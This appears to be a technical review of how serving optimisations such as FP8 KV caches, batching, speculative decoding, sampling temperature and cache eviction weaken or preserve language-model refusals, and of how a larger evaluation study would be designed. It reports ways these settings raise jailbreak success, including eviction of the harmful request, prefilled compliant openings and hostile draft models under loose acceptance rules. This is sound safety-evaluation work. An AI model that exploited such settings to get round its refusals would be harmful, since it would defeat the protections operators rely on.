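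| Model | KL divergence with an 8-bit integer cache |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B (mixture of experts) | 0.377 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.108 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B (mixture of experts) | 0.039 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.024 |

When rounded to 4 bits, the two Qwen models had divergences of 0.087 and 0.117, about the same as Gemma 4 31B had when rounded to 8 bits.

The order was reversed in the older generation. In tests by Xu and colleagues, an 8-bit integer cache raised Gemma-2-9B's perplexity from 7.73 to 7.74 and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 6.52 to 6.90. An operator who relied on these earlier results would have wrongly trusted the newer Gemma and worried needlessly about the newer Qwen, at least for text prediction.

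The reversal may not extend to FP8 or to refusal. The integer caches in the two studies also differ somewhat, because llama.cpp rotates the vectors before rounding, which spreads outliers across channels. In the older generation, Mistral-7B lost refusals with hardly any change in perplexity, so Qwen 3.6's low divergence doesn't guarantee stable refusals. Qwen 3.6's divergence was also concentrated in long documents, which tests with short harmful prompts don't cover.

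Some newer models also have sliding-window layers, in which each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. The window is 128 tokens in gpt-oss-20b and 512 in Gemma-4-E2B, a small Gemma 4 model that uses sliding windows in three out of every four layers. The cache for such a layer stops growing once the window is full, so FP8 saves little memory there. Kübler and colleagues recommend keeping the sliding-window layers of gpt-oss-20b at 16 bits, mainly for speed.

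That recommendation leaves FP8 only in the layers that can attend to the whole conversation. Only those layers can attend directly to an operator's safety instructions from thousands of tokens back. Rounding errors there might weaken the effect of distant instructions more than in a model where every layer attends to the full context, though this is an inference from the design. Xu and colleagues did test refusal in Gemma-2-9B, which also has sliding-window layers, but its 4,096-token windows are far longer than the harmful prompts it received, so those tests did not cover distant instructions.

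## Batching, speculative decoding and cache eviction

Operators rarely turn on FP8 alone. A production server also groups requests into batches, may use a small model to draft text for the large one, and sometimes discards part of the cache. Any of these can change an answer even at 16 bits, so a test of FP8 in isolation may miss the effects of combining it with these settings.

### Why batch size can change an answer

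Loading the weights from memory takes much of the decoding time, so a server loads them once to compute the next token for many requests. With continuous batching, requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so the batch size keeps changing.

Batch size can change a model's answer to a prompt, even though the other requests in the batch don't enter the calculation for that prompt. It affects how the GPU splits up long sums, and the order of addition can change the result in floating-point arithmetic. As with the Hopper fault, rounding can discard small terms that would count if the GPU added them together first. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two candidates have almost equal scores, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

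Storing the cache in FP8 could remove these differences or enlarge them. Between 8 and 16, E4M3 can represent only whole numbers, so 13.200 and 13.201 both round to 13, but 13.499 rounds to 13 and 13.501 rounds to 14.

### What batching does to refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies of this question, all with 16-bit weights and greedy decoding. An ICML workshop accepted the paper, so it has had some outside review, unlike the self-published FP8 reports.

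The first study ran the same prompts through Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time and in batches of up to 32. The automatic label changed for 0.51% of safety answers and 0.14% of answers to ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. At face value, batching affects safety answers nearly four times as often as knowledge and reasoning answers.

Most of that gap may come from the scoring. Kadadekar read 63 answers whose labels had changed and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as refusals that the model had reworded. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%, close to the 0.14% for ordinary questions. Those questions have a single correct letter, so rewording is much less likely to cause a scoring error. Only one person reviewed the answers, so the corrected rate is approximate.

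Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), published on the website that hosts the project's reports, repeats the study and reports changed labels for 27 of 1,605 safety answers (1.68%) and 5 of 1,200 ordinary ones (0.42%). This gives limited support for the original gap, because the project chose the prompts partly for having changed in the first run. Many of them would be expected to change again with greedy decoding on the same kind of GPU. Each prompt also appears at five batch sizes, so the 27 changes could come from as few as six prompts.

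Batching still seems to affect these models much less than an FP8 cache does. In Report 145, which used the same three models and similar prompts and scoring, the FP8 cache changed 145 of 1,554 safety labels, or 9.3%, about 18 times the uncorrected rate for batching. Some of those changes may also be reworded refusals, since Report 145 relied on automatic rules too.

The second study extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 answers. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as labels for ordinary questions, so the gap disappeared. The changes leaned towards caution, with 159 refusals gained and 81 lost. The share of safety answers that changed ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the safety training method didn't predict which models would be fragile.

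How often batching made any change to the wording of a model's answers was a better predictor (r = 0.91). It can serve as a simple screen, because comparing two texts doesn't require a judge. Part of the correlation is inevitable, though, since a label can change only if the text does.

In the third study, Kadadekar tested whether the content of other requests in a batch affects safety behaviour. If it did, one customer's traffic could weaken the refusals another customer gets. The test found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more. Kadadekar could confirm that the server had processed requests together for only 22.1% of them, and any that were processed separately would tend to hide an effect.

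Of the 31 refusal decisions that changed in that study, 28 went from refusal to compliance, but the 31 come from three versions of the batch, so the same prompt may count up to three times. The published percentages imply splits of 8 to 1, 9 to 1 and 11 to 1 for the three versions. Splits this similar are more consistent with an effect of batching itself than with an effect of the neighbouring requests.

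The fourth study tested the cause directly. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode that keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. Kadadekar took 55 answers whose labels had changed in the first study and ran them again on an H100, a Hopper GPU. In the standard mode 22 labels changed, while in the batch-invariant mode all the labels and text stayed the same.

This is good evidence that the order of additions causes these changes, at least in vLLM 0.19.1 with small models. However, the original run used a laptop GPU, and 33 of the 55 changes didn't recur on the H100, so an operator can't assume that prompts found to be fragile on one GPU are also fragile on another.

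Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 138-143*, which covers the project's batch studies and related work, includes no model above 14.8B parameters.

### Speculative decoding at temperature zero

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking five tokens together takes little longer than generating one, because the server loads the large model's weights only once. The more proposals the large model accepts, the more time the server saves.

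With greedy decoding, the server keeps a drafted token only if the large model would have generated the same one. At the first mismatch, it substitutes the large model's token and starts a new draft. The draft model therefore affects the speed but shouldn't affect the answer, even if it would comply with every harmful request on its own.

The project tested speculative decoding in Report 144, whose results appear in Chimeraforge's *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6 — Extended Appendices*. Three pairs of models answered 468 safety prompts each. The server used either the standard acceptance rule or "typical acceptance", a looser rule that accepts any token to which the large model gives a high enough probability.

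| Large and small model | Refusals lost and gained, standard rule | Lost and gained, typical acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B and 1B | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B and 1.5B | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.5B | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

None of these differences is significant. Another appendix table gives identical scores for every task with and without typical acceptance. Those scores can't be right for a pair that lost two refusals and gained none, unless the two tables use different labels. The effect is tiny either way.

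Under the standard rule, only 90.7% of answers exactly matched the large model's own, although in theory all of them should. This is probably because checking several tokens in one pass can change the order in which numbers are added, as batching can.

In the most convincing experiment, the project retrained the 1B Llama draft model on human preference data with the preferences reversed, so that it favoured the answers people had rejected. All 4,006 answers were identical to those with the ordinary draft model. A draft model with 4-bit weights also made no difference. At temperature zero, an operator can probably compress the draft model without affecting refusals, since only the large model's precision matters.

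When the project switched both models from FP16 to BF16, the text of 47% to 64% of answers changed, while the largest change in any task's safety score was 2.7 points. A comparison of an FP8 cache with a 16-bit one will therefore include many changed answers that are weak evidence of any effect specific to FP8. The difference between FP16 and BF16 gives a rough idea of how many.

### The 70B test

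Report 144 also includes one of the few refusal tests at production scale. The large model was Llama-3.1-70B with 4-bit AWQ weights, and the draft model was an 8B Llama at 16 bits. Together they refused 83.9% of AdvBench prompts, with a 95% interval of 78.3% to 88.4%.

The project counts this as a pass, but the appendices compare it only with an approximate reference value of 85%. They list no run of the 70B model on its own, so the result can't show whether speculative decoding changed the model's refusals.

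Across all 468 safety prompts, which also cover social bias, truthfulness and jailbreak-style requests, the 70B pair scored 36.3%, while the three small models used as verifiers in the main experiment scored 77% to 79% on their own. The difference could come from the 4-bit weights, the scoring rules, the speculative decoding or the model itself. A baseline run would have narrowed down the cause.

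In the 70B test, the speculative decoding settings made little difference to the score. It was the same under both acceptance rules and varied by at most 0.36 points as the number of drafted tokens rose from 1 to 12.

### When the checking model has a damaged cache

The large model decides every token, so damage to its cache directly affects the answer. When Xu and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B as the checking model and stored its cache in 4 bits, its refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero. The model accepted 23.5% of the drafted tokens, and the server produced 17 tokens per second. Xu and colleagues describe both figures as plausible for normal operation, so an operator monitoring only speed and acceptance would not have noticed the drop in refusals.

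Speculative decoding isn't the cause here, since the same model lost 90% of its AdvBench refusals at 4 bits without it. The baseline refusal rate of 63.2% is puzzling, though. It matches 12 out of 19, and the team's own set contains 19 direct harmful requests. Qwen refused 18 of those at 16 bits without speculative decoding. If both tests used that set, the baseline with speculative decoding had six fewer refusals. Greedy speculative decoding shouldn't cause that difference, so the software or the labelling probably differed between the two tests.

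The acceptance rate might work as an alarm if the operator knew the normal rate for each kind of prompt. For the small models in Report 144, the average rate was 60% on AdvBench and 26% on a general knowledge test. A rate of 23.5% would therefore be unusually low for harmful prompts but close to normal for knowledge questions. Live traffic mixes both kinds of prompt, and the normal rate also depends on which draft and target models are paired.

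No published refusal test seems to combine speculative decoding with an FP8 cache. With greedy decoding, combining them would probably lose about as many refusals as the large model loses under FP8 alone.

### Why sampling is a separate case

At temperature zero, a model refuses whenever the best refusing token outscores the best complying one, however narrowly. Above zero, the server samples each token with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. If those two tokens were the only options and the refusing one scored m higher, the probability of compliance would be 1 / (1 + e^(m/T)).

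Suppose the margin is 2 at 16 bits and an FP8 cache reduces it to 1.5.

| Temperature | Chance of compliance at 16 bits | With the FP8 cache |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 1.0 | 11.9% | 18.2% |

A test with greedy decoding would show no change, while at a temperature of 1.0 the same loss of margin would add 6 percentage points. This is a reason to expect precision and temperature to interact.

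Models become less consistent as the temperature rises. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which used 876 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at 1.0. Lower consistency doesn't necessarily mean higher compliance. Across the study's four models, compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0, possibly because some answers were too incoherent to count as help. However, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that higher temperatures weaken refusals that hold under greedy decoding.

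With sampling, whether a draft model can affect the answer also depends on the acceptance rule. The standard rule accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the large and small models give it. After a rejection, the server samples from the tokens to which the draft model gave too little probability, in proportion to the shortfall. If the large model would refuse 90% of the time and the draft model 60%, the draft model proposes compliance 40% of the time. The server accepts a quarter of those proposals (0.1/0.4), so the pair complies 10% of the time, exactly as the large model would alone.

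A looser rule breaks this balance. If the server accepted every token the large model gave a probability of at least 5%, it would accept all the compliant tokens the draft model proposed, and the pair would comply 40% of the time. Report 144 tested typical acceptance only at temperature zero, where the large model puts all its probability on one token and the looser rule should behave like the standard one. Its hostile draft model therefore could not do harm. Repeating the experiment at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.0 would be a much harder test.

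### Precision crossed with temperature

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models from six families at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, with weights at 16 bits, in 8-bit integers (GPTQ) and in 4-bit integers (AWQ). A panel of six models judged the resulting answers, about 322,000 in total.

With 4-bit weights, attack success stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. It rose most clearly in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, from 18.5% to 36.0%. Changing the temperature often had little effect on average attack success, but it made individual decisions unstable in vulnerable models, with a flip rate of up to 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0.

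The two settings mostly didn't compound. Prasad and Pal's index of the combined effect ran from −0.195 to +0.045, where a negative value means the two together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. This counts against the margin model's prediction, at least for integer weights. It is weaker evidence about an FP8 cache, which rounds different numbers in a different way.

Their AWQ results also look much milder than Kadadekar's, in which Llama-3.2-1B's refusal fell by 62 points under the same method. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, but the contrast makes it a little more likely that a change of software, and not only rounding, caused some of Kadadekar's losses.

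### Dropping tokens from the cache

Cache eviction saves memory by discarding the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant, usually those that have received little attention. Keeping a quarter of the tokens cuts the cache to a quarter of its size. FP8 cuts it to half, and an operator could combine the two to reach an eighth.

Eviction causes a larger error than rounding. In the earlier example of an outlier channel, FP8 reduced a token's share of the attention from 50% to 37%. If the server evicts that token, its share falls to zero and the remaining tokens share all the attention. Some methods instead average several tokens into one entry, which loses the differences between them.

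Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, tested an eviction method called FastKV on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 25% of the tokens. Over ten random seeds, attack success (the share of jailbreak attempts that get a harmful answer) rose from 44.0% to 50.6% for prompts written by the same model, and from 29.9% to 63.2% for prompts written by a different model.

Llama-3.1-8B was one of the models least affected by rounding, losing only 1.7% of its AdvBench refusals with a 3-bit cache. That test used plain requests and the eviction test used jailbreaks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that keeps refusing with a low-precision cache may not do so when cache entries are evicted.

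Ni and Lao suggest that the text surrounding a harmful request in a jailbreak can attract so much attention that the server evicts the request's words from its cache, leaving the model too little evidence to refuse. Sometimes the server instead keeps a few alarming words and evicts the actual question, and the model produces a stock refusal unrelated to it.

The paper's proposed repair, AnchorKV, averages a layer's keys over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and takes the difference as a direction. The server then lowers the priority of tokens whose keys point in that direction, which makes it more likely to evict them. This does not fit well with the paper's first explanation, that the problem comes from losing the harmful words. Removing more of the request may leave the model with nothing harmful to answer. The paper also reports that too strong a penalty backfires because it removes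 the content of the prompt.

The direction could be useful for studying FP8 because it lies in the keys, which an FP8 cache rounds. Testers could therefore measure the rounding error along it without converting from another part of the model, a step that Xu and colleagues did not explain. On unseen prompts, the direction ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.6% of the time, but some of that success may reflect style, because the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and a language model wrote the harmless ones.

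Eviction doesn't always help attackers. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of attack on four model families in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, a benchmark presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL. Some automatically optimised or encoded attacks failed under compression, either because the server evicted the harmful request or because compression disrupted the optimisation. However, aggressive merging in the early layers stopped some attention heads from working properly, and attacks written by people succeeded more often. A modified merging method reduced their success rate to zero.

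If an attack fails because eviction removed the request from the cache, the model hasn't refused it. The model may have answered a harmless remnant of the prompt, and it might also answer only a remnant of a legitimate user's request. A test of eviction therefore needs harmless requests as well, and a judge that can tell a refusal from an irrelevant answer.

FP8 could in principle change which tokens the server evicts, because rounded keys give slightly different attention scores. A token just above the cutoff at 16 bits might fall below it under FP8, and the server would then evict it because of a small rounding error. Whether this affects refusals is unknown.

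### Combinations tested so far

Two settings interact if their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, if FP8 and large batches each lower the refusal rate by 1 point, they would lower it by 2 points together without an interaction. If they instead lower it by 5, testing them separately would miss most of the drop. Detecting an interaction requires runs with neither setting, with each alone and with both.

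| Settings combined | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 cache and batches of 1, 4 or 8 (Report 145) | Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | No interaction detected |
| FP8 cache and larger batches, prefix caching or higher temperature, one at a time (Report 152) | Five models up to about 4B | No change on harmful prompts |
| 4-bit cache and a temperature of 0.6 (Xu and colleagues) | Mistral-7B | 15.6% of refusals lost, against 15.2% with greedy decoding |
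| 4-bit cache and speculative decoding (Xu and colleagues) | Qwen-2.5-7B | All refusals lost |
| Integer weights and temperature (Prasad and Pal) | Nine models from six families | Combined effect mostly smaller than the sum |
| Integer weights and simultaneous requests (Chimeraforge) | Three models, 1B to 3B | No interaction detected |
| 4-bit weights and speculative decoding (Report 144) | Llama-3.1-70B | No baseline for comparison |

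Report 145 found no significant interaction between FP8 and batching (p = 0.98 and 0.998). But by the project's own estimate, each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 7 to 8 points, so an interaction of 2 or 3 points would probably have gone undetected.

The test of integer weights with simultaneous requests is even weaker. It sent one, four or eight requests at once to Ollama, a program for running models locally, and the p-value for the interaction was 1.0000. A value that high suggests that the number of requests changed no scores, perhaps because Ollama processed them one at a time. If so, the experiment did not test batching.

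For models above 4B parameters, there seem to be no published refusal tests that combine an FP8 cache with changes in batch size, temperature, speculative decoding or eviction. For smaller models, there are still no tests that include speculative decoding or eviction, or that change three settings together. Operators usually split a 70B model across several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a sum and the server adds the parts, which again changes the order of additions. Kadadekar's batch studies don't cover this set-up, even at 16 bits.

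## What a study at 7B to 70B would have to show

Kadadekar's *Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6* describes three planned studies that would extend the FP8 tests beyond small models and short prompts. Report 151 would run the standard prompt sets on models of 7B to 72B parameters. Report 150 would test contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and Report 153 would compare FP8 with other low-precision caches. All three need rented data-centre GPUs. Kadadekar set 24 October 2026 as the date for deciding whether to go ahead. The decision would depend partly on a fellowship from the AI company Anthropic that would pay for the computing. None of the reports seems to have appeared.

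Banterhearts set two pass criteria for Report 151 before seeing the data, which is good practice. The confidence interval for the pooled odds ratio must contain 1, and at least 95% of the comparisons, each covering one model on one prompt set, must pass the equivalence test at 3 points. Both criteria have flaws that a new study could avoid.

### Why an interval containing 1 proves little

A small study meets the first half of the criterion more easily than a large one. Suppose that under FP8 a model stops refusing 4% of all prompts and starts refusing another 2%, so its refusal rate falls by 2 percentage points.

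| | 300 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals lost and gained | 12 and 6 | 120 and 60 |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 2.0 (0.75 to 5.3) | 2.0 (1.5 to 2.7) |
| Does the interval contain 1? | Yes | No |
| Fall in refusal rate (90% interval) | 2 points (−0.3 to 4.3) | 2 points (1.3 to 2.7) |
| Equivalent within 3 points? | No | Yes |

The larger study gives much better evidence that the fall is under 3 points, yet it fails the odds-ratio test that the smaller one passes. A real example comes from the five-turn conversations in Report 145, where the odds of an acceptable answer were 2.06 times as high at 16 bits as under FP8, with an interval from 0.61 to 6.99. That interval contains 1 but is also compatible with a nearly sevenfold difference.

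The project doesn't apply the rule consistently either. In Report 152, the pooled interval ran from 1.32 to 2.69, which excludes 1 and would be a failure in Report 151. Banterhearts counts the experiment as a pass for another part of the certificate, because the changes were over-refusals and didn't depend much on the serving settings.

The pooled odds ratio also mixes two kinds of error, so fewer over-refusals on XSTest could offset lost refusals on HarmBench. A better study would analyse harmful and harmless requests separately and replace the pooled ratio with an equivalence test for each model.

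### How many prompts each model needs

The number of prompts depends on how many answers change. If a share d of the prompts are discordant and there is no net effect, the standard error of the change in refusal rate is √(d/n), where n is the number of prompts. To pass the equivalence test, the estimated change must lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin. With no true difference, 80% of estimates fall within 1.282 standard errors of zero. A study with 80% power therefore needs a margin of 1.645 + 1.282, or 2.93, standard errors. Solving for n gives:

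n ≈ 8.56 × d / margin²

| Discordant pairs | Prompts for a 3-point margin | Prompts for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 856 |
| 5% | 476 | 4,282 |
| 10% | 952 | 8,564 |
| 15% | 1,427 | 12,846 |

Published rates of discordance vary widely. With an FP8 cache, less than 1% of pairs changed in Report 149 and nearly 10% of refusal pairs changed in Report 145. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that 8-bit weights changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts in three models of 3B to 4B parameters, with no significant change in the overall rate. A study that includes borderline prompts should probably plan for 10% discordance.

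These numbers hold only if FP8 has no net effect on the refusal rate. If FP8 lowers the rate by 1 point, a study with 5% discordance needs about 770 prompts instead of 476 to show that the drop is under 3 points. If the true drop is 2 points, the study needs about 3,100.

The standard prompt sets are too small for the separate tests that the Banterhearts criterion requires. If the outcomes of five of JailbreakBench's 100 prompts changed, the test would fail at a 3-point margin, whichever way they changed. If FP8 changed 5% of outcomes on average, equally often in each direction, the test would pass about 53% of the time on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, 70% on HarmBench's 400, and 37% on XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Even if a harmless FP8 setting had an 80% chance of passing each comparison, it would pass at least 38 of 40 independent comparisons less than 1% of the time.

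A study can therefore realistically meet the 95% requirement only if very few answers change, which is most likely with easy, blatant prompts, the ones least able to reveal a small loss. Combining all the harmful prompts into one test per model would avoid this problem. AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT together have 1,333 prompts, though testers would have to remove any duplicates.

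When no refusals disappear, the rule of three applies instead. Zero losses in 300 independent refusals puts the true loss rate below about 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 refusals.

Repeating the same prompts adds much less information than using new ones. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of times each prompt appears and r is the correlation between its outcomes. If 300 prompts each appear under six server settings and r is 0.9, the 1,800 answers give about as much information as 327 independent ones. The extra runs show whether the settings matter, but do little to rule out rare losses on other prompts.

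### How many families

The same reasoning applies to model families. If testers draw k families at random and all of them pass, up to 1 − 0.05^(1/k) of all families could still fail, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 63% for three families and 26% for ten. Getting it below 5% would take 59 families, more than any study is likely to test.

Testers pick popular model families rather than a random sample, and popular families could be more or less robust than the rest. This is less of a problem for operators, who mostly use popular models too, but a certificate should therefore list the families it covers instead of a range of sizes.

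Each family also needs to be tested separately, because a pooled result can hide one that fails. Requiring every family to pass doesn't make the test more lenient, so it needs no correction for multiple testing, but it does make harmless settings fail more often. If each of ten families has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 11% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each test needs about 98% power, which takes roughly 860 prompts at 5% discordance and 1,720 at 10%.

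Testing several sizes from the same release would show whether a result changes with scale. Qwen 2.5 is the obvious place to start, since its 7B model refused less often under FP8 and the family also has 14B, 32B and 72B models. If the drop in refusals shrank steadily from 7B to 72B, that would be much better evidence that larger models are less affected than a comparison between a small Qwen and a large Llama.

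### Telling a precision effect from noise

A second 16-bit run can show how many answers change without FP8 (the noise floor), but only if something harmless differs between the two runs. Kaya regenerated 100 answers from each of two models, using greedy decoding and keeping each model's weights and software the same, and every answer was identical. On a production server, testers could vary the batch size, or run the model once in FP16 and once in BF16.

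With random sampling, many more labels change between runs at the same precision. At a temperature of 0.7, two 16-bit runs of Qwen2.5-3B gave different labels on 15.1% of Kaya's prompts, while a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run differed on 18.1%. For Llama-3.2-3B the figures were 18.9% and 19.4%. Someone who saw only the 4-bit comparison might conclude that rounding changed nearly a fifth of the labels, when most of those would have changed anyway.

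The refusal rate might shift because of the particular errors that rounding introduces, or because any disturbance of that size weakens refusal. Measuring a noise floor doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Kaya tested both with 4-bit weights, in a study whose plan was fixed before the main data came in.

Two of the three models behaved differently at 4 bits than at 16. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests at 4 bits, up from 18.0% at 16 bits. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts at 4 bits, down from 45.0%. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

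Kaya then used the rounding error in each weight, which is the rounded value minus the original, to build nine altered 16-bit models. One had the error with its sign reversed. Six had random errors of the same overall size, made either by shuffling the real errors or by drawing new ones from a normal distribution. The last two had the real error, halved in one and doubled in the other.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, change in harmful answers | Llama-3.2-3B, change in jailbreaks answered |
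|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Real error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The pattern of the rounding error, rather than its size alone, seems to determine the direction of the change in refusal. Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero, while the real error had a larger effect as its size grew. Reversing the real error also reversed the direction of each estimate, though neither reversed result is significant on its own.

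Six random versions is a small sample. In Llama they ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so a tester who built only one could have found a sizeable change in either direction. The study's method is useful, but its results cover 4-bit weights in small models and don't predict the effect of an FP8 cache.

Testers could adapt it by computing the FP8 rounding error of each cached key and adding back a shuffled, reversed or enlarged version. Shuffling errors between tokens within a channel would keep the largest errors in the outlier channels but separate them from particular tokens. Shuffling between channels would spread the largest errors across channels. If only shuffling within channels removed Qwen's refusals, the outlier channels would be the likely cause. This method needs modified software, so it makes most sense for models that have already failed an ordinary test.

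Random cache errors should cancel more fully than weight errors over a large set of prompts, because cache errors change with the text while a weight error is the same for every prompt.

A study also needs a positive control, a setting that is known to remove refusals. The best candidate is Qwen-2.5-7B with an E5M2 cache, which lost 30.3% of its refusals when Xu and colleagues ran it in vLLM. If a new study found no loss in this setting, its other null results would be hard to trust until the testers found out why. The cause could be a different attention routine or a faulty judge.

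That control wouldn't show whether the test can detect a loss in a 70B model, and there is no known FP8 failure at that size. A 2-bit cache would remove most refusals, but detecting such a large loss would be little evidence that the test can detect small ones. It would be more informative to increase the FP8 error until the model starts to lose refusals. A model that keeps refusing at four times the normal error has a larger margin than one that starts to fail at 1.5 times.

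### Settings and prompts

Each model would need at least seven runs.

| Weights | Cache | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | Baseline |
| 16-bit | 16-bit, with a different batch size | Noise floor |
| 16-bit | E4M3, all scale factors 1.0 | What many operators get by default |
| 16-bit | E4M3, calibrated scale factors | Effect of calibration |
| 16-bit | E5M2 | Effect of coarser steps |
| FP8 | 16-bit | Effect of the weights alone |
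| FP8 | E4M3, calibrated scale factors | Both together |

A study probably doesn't need to repeat its E5M2 run with calibrated scale factors, because E5M2's range already covers almost any key or value. Where vLLM also computes attention in FP8, the study may need an extra E4M3 run with 16-bit attention arithmetic to show how much of any loss comes from storage.

The 16-bit runs are hardest to arrange for the largest models. The weights of a 72B model take up about 144 GB at 16 bits and half that in FP8. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* used FP8 weights to fit Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU. An FP8 cache then raised perplexity, a measure of text-prediction error, by only 0.95% relative to a 16-bit cache, and by 0.88% when the first layer's cache stayed at 16 bits. But all of these runs used FP8 weights, so the comparison can't show the effect of FP8 weights.

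The harmful prompts need to include requests that the model only just refuses, because a model may still refuse blatant ones after its refusals have weakened. Testers can adjust the difficulty with Kaya's method of supplying the start of a compliant answer. Qwen2.5-3B at 16 bits complied with only 1.6% of requests with nothing supplied and 10.9% with two tokens supplied. Using 4-bit weights raised those rates by 2.7 and 6.8 points. Llama's change appeared on jailbreak prompts where the model chose its own opening, but disappeared when Kaya supplied one. A study should therefore use both supplied openings and jailbreak prompts that let the model choose its own.

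Testers also have to avoid choosing prompts by their results. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, 4-bit weights raised Qwen3-4B's compliance by 10 points. On 400 new prompts the rise was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction. Testers can use a pilot to decide which kind of prompt to use, but they should draw their conclusion from prompts that were not in the pilot.

XSTest may not be enough to measure over-refusal. With 4-bit weights, Llama-3.2-3B refused XSTest's safe prompts about as often as before, but its refusal rate on 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. Kaya hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. If the result holds, part of Llama's apparent improvement on jailbreaks came from refusing more prompts that looked like jailbreaks, whether or not they were harmful.

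Long-context tests may need to go beyond 32,000 tokens. In retrieval tests by Kurtić and colleagues, the losses with the most heavily compressed caches were mainly between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. FP8 matched the more precise methods in those tests, but nobody has checked refusal at that length.

Sending 952 prompts with 128,000 tokens of context each means processing about 122 million tokens per run. Testers could cut this sharply by placing the same long text before many prompts and turning on prefix caching, so the server processes the text only once. They should still use several texts, since an unusual one could affect every answer that follows it.

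Ten families at two sizes each make 20 models. With seven runs per model on about 1,700 harmful prompts and the 460 harmless ones from XSTest and Kaya's jailbreak-style set, the study would produce about 300,000 answers, not counting long-context tests. Prasad and Pal collected slightly more for their study of weights and temperature, though most of their models were probably cheaper to run than a 70B model.

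### Checking the judge

A poor judge can make FP8 look harmless. Suppose it flags a share s of the answers that comply with harmful requests and a share f of those that don't. If these rates are the same at both precisions, the measured change in the compliance rate is s − f times the true change.

In Kaya's study, 38.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers were harmful by human labels in the test with a supplied opening. The judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, flagged 21.1%, and people agreed with about nine in ten of those flags. It therefore caught roughly half of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. With such a judge, a true rise of 6 points in compliance would appear as about 2.7 points and could pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin. Testing more prompts would make this mistake more likely, because the confidence interval around the 2.7-point estimate would narrow.

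Truncated answers seem to be the main reason the human and judge labels disagree. Kaya limited answers to 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit Qwen model's answers reached the limit. Many had just begun to comply when they were cut off. The human label for these was usually "harmful", but the judge's label often was not. A longer limit would probably reduce the disagreement.

Agreement between judges doesn't rule out this kind of error, since two models can miss the same answers. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 148*, the study behind the project's agreement threshold, compared five automatic judges on 13,724 answers from Report 145. GPT-4o, the only outside model, labelled just 94 answers. In a follow-up, *Technical Report 167*, the project tried to predict when the choice of judge would affect the labels. The planned test failed or lacked enough data, and agreement depended on which models were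 on the panel.

People need to read only some of the answers. Kaya labelled all the pairs where the judge saw a difference between precisions, plus 25 random pairs from each of the two groups where it saw none. The answers appeared in random order, with nothing to show which model had written them. At 5% discordance, 1,700 prompts would yield 85 changed pairs, which two people could read in a day or two.

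The random sample needs to be larger than Kaya's, though. For Qwen, 25 pairs represented 393 prompts that the judge had labelled harmless at both precisions. Each pair therefore counted for about 16 prompts, and one missed change could move the result by nearly 3 points. This helps explain why the human labels gave such a wide interval, from 6.0 to 33.4, around a rise of 19.4 points. Kaya was also the only annotator. With a second annotator, the study could measure how consistent the labels are.

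### Fixing the software

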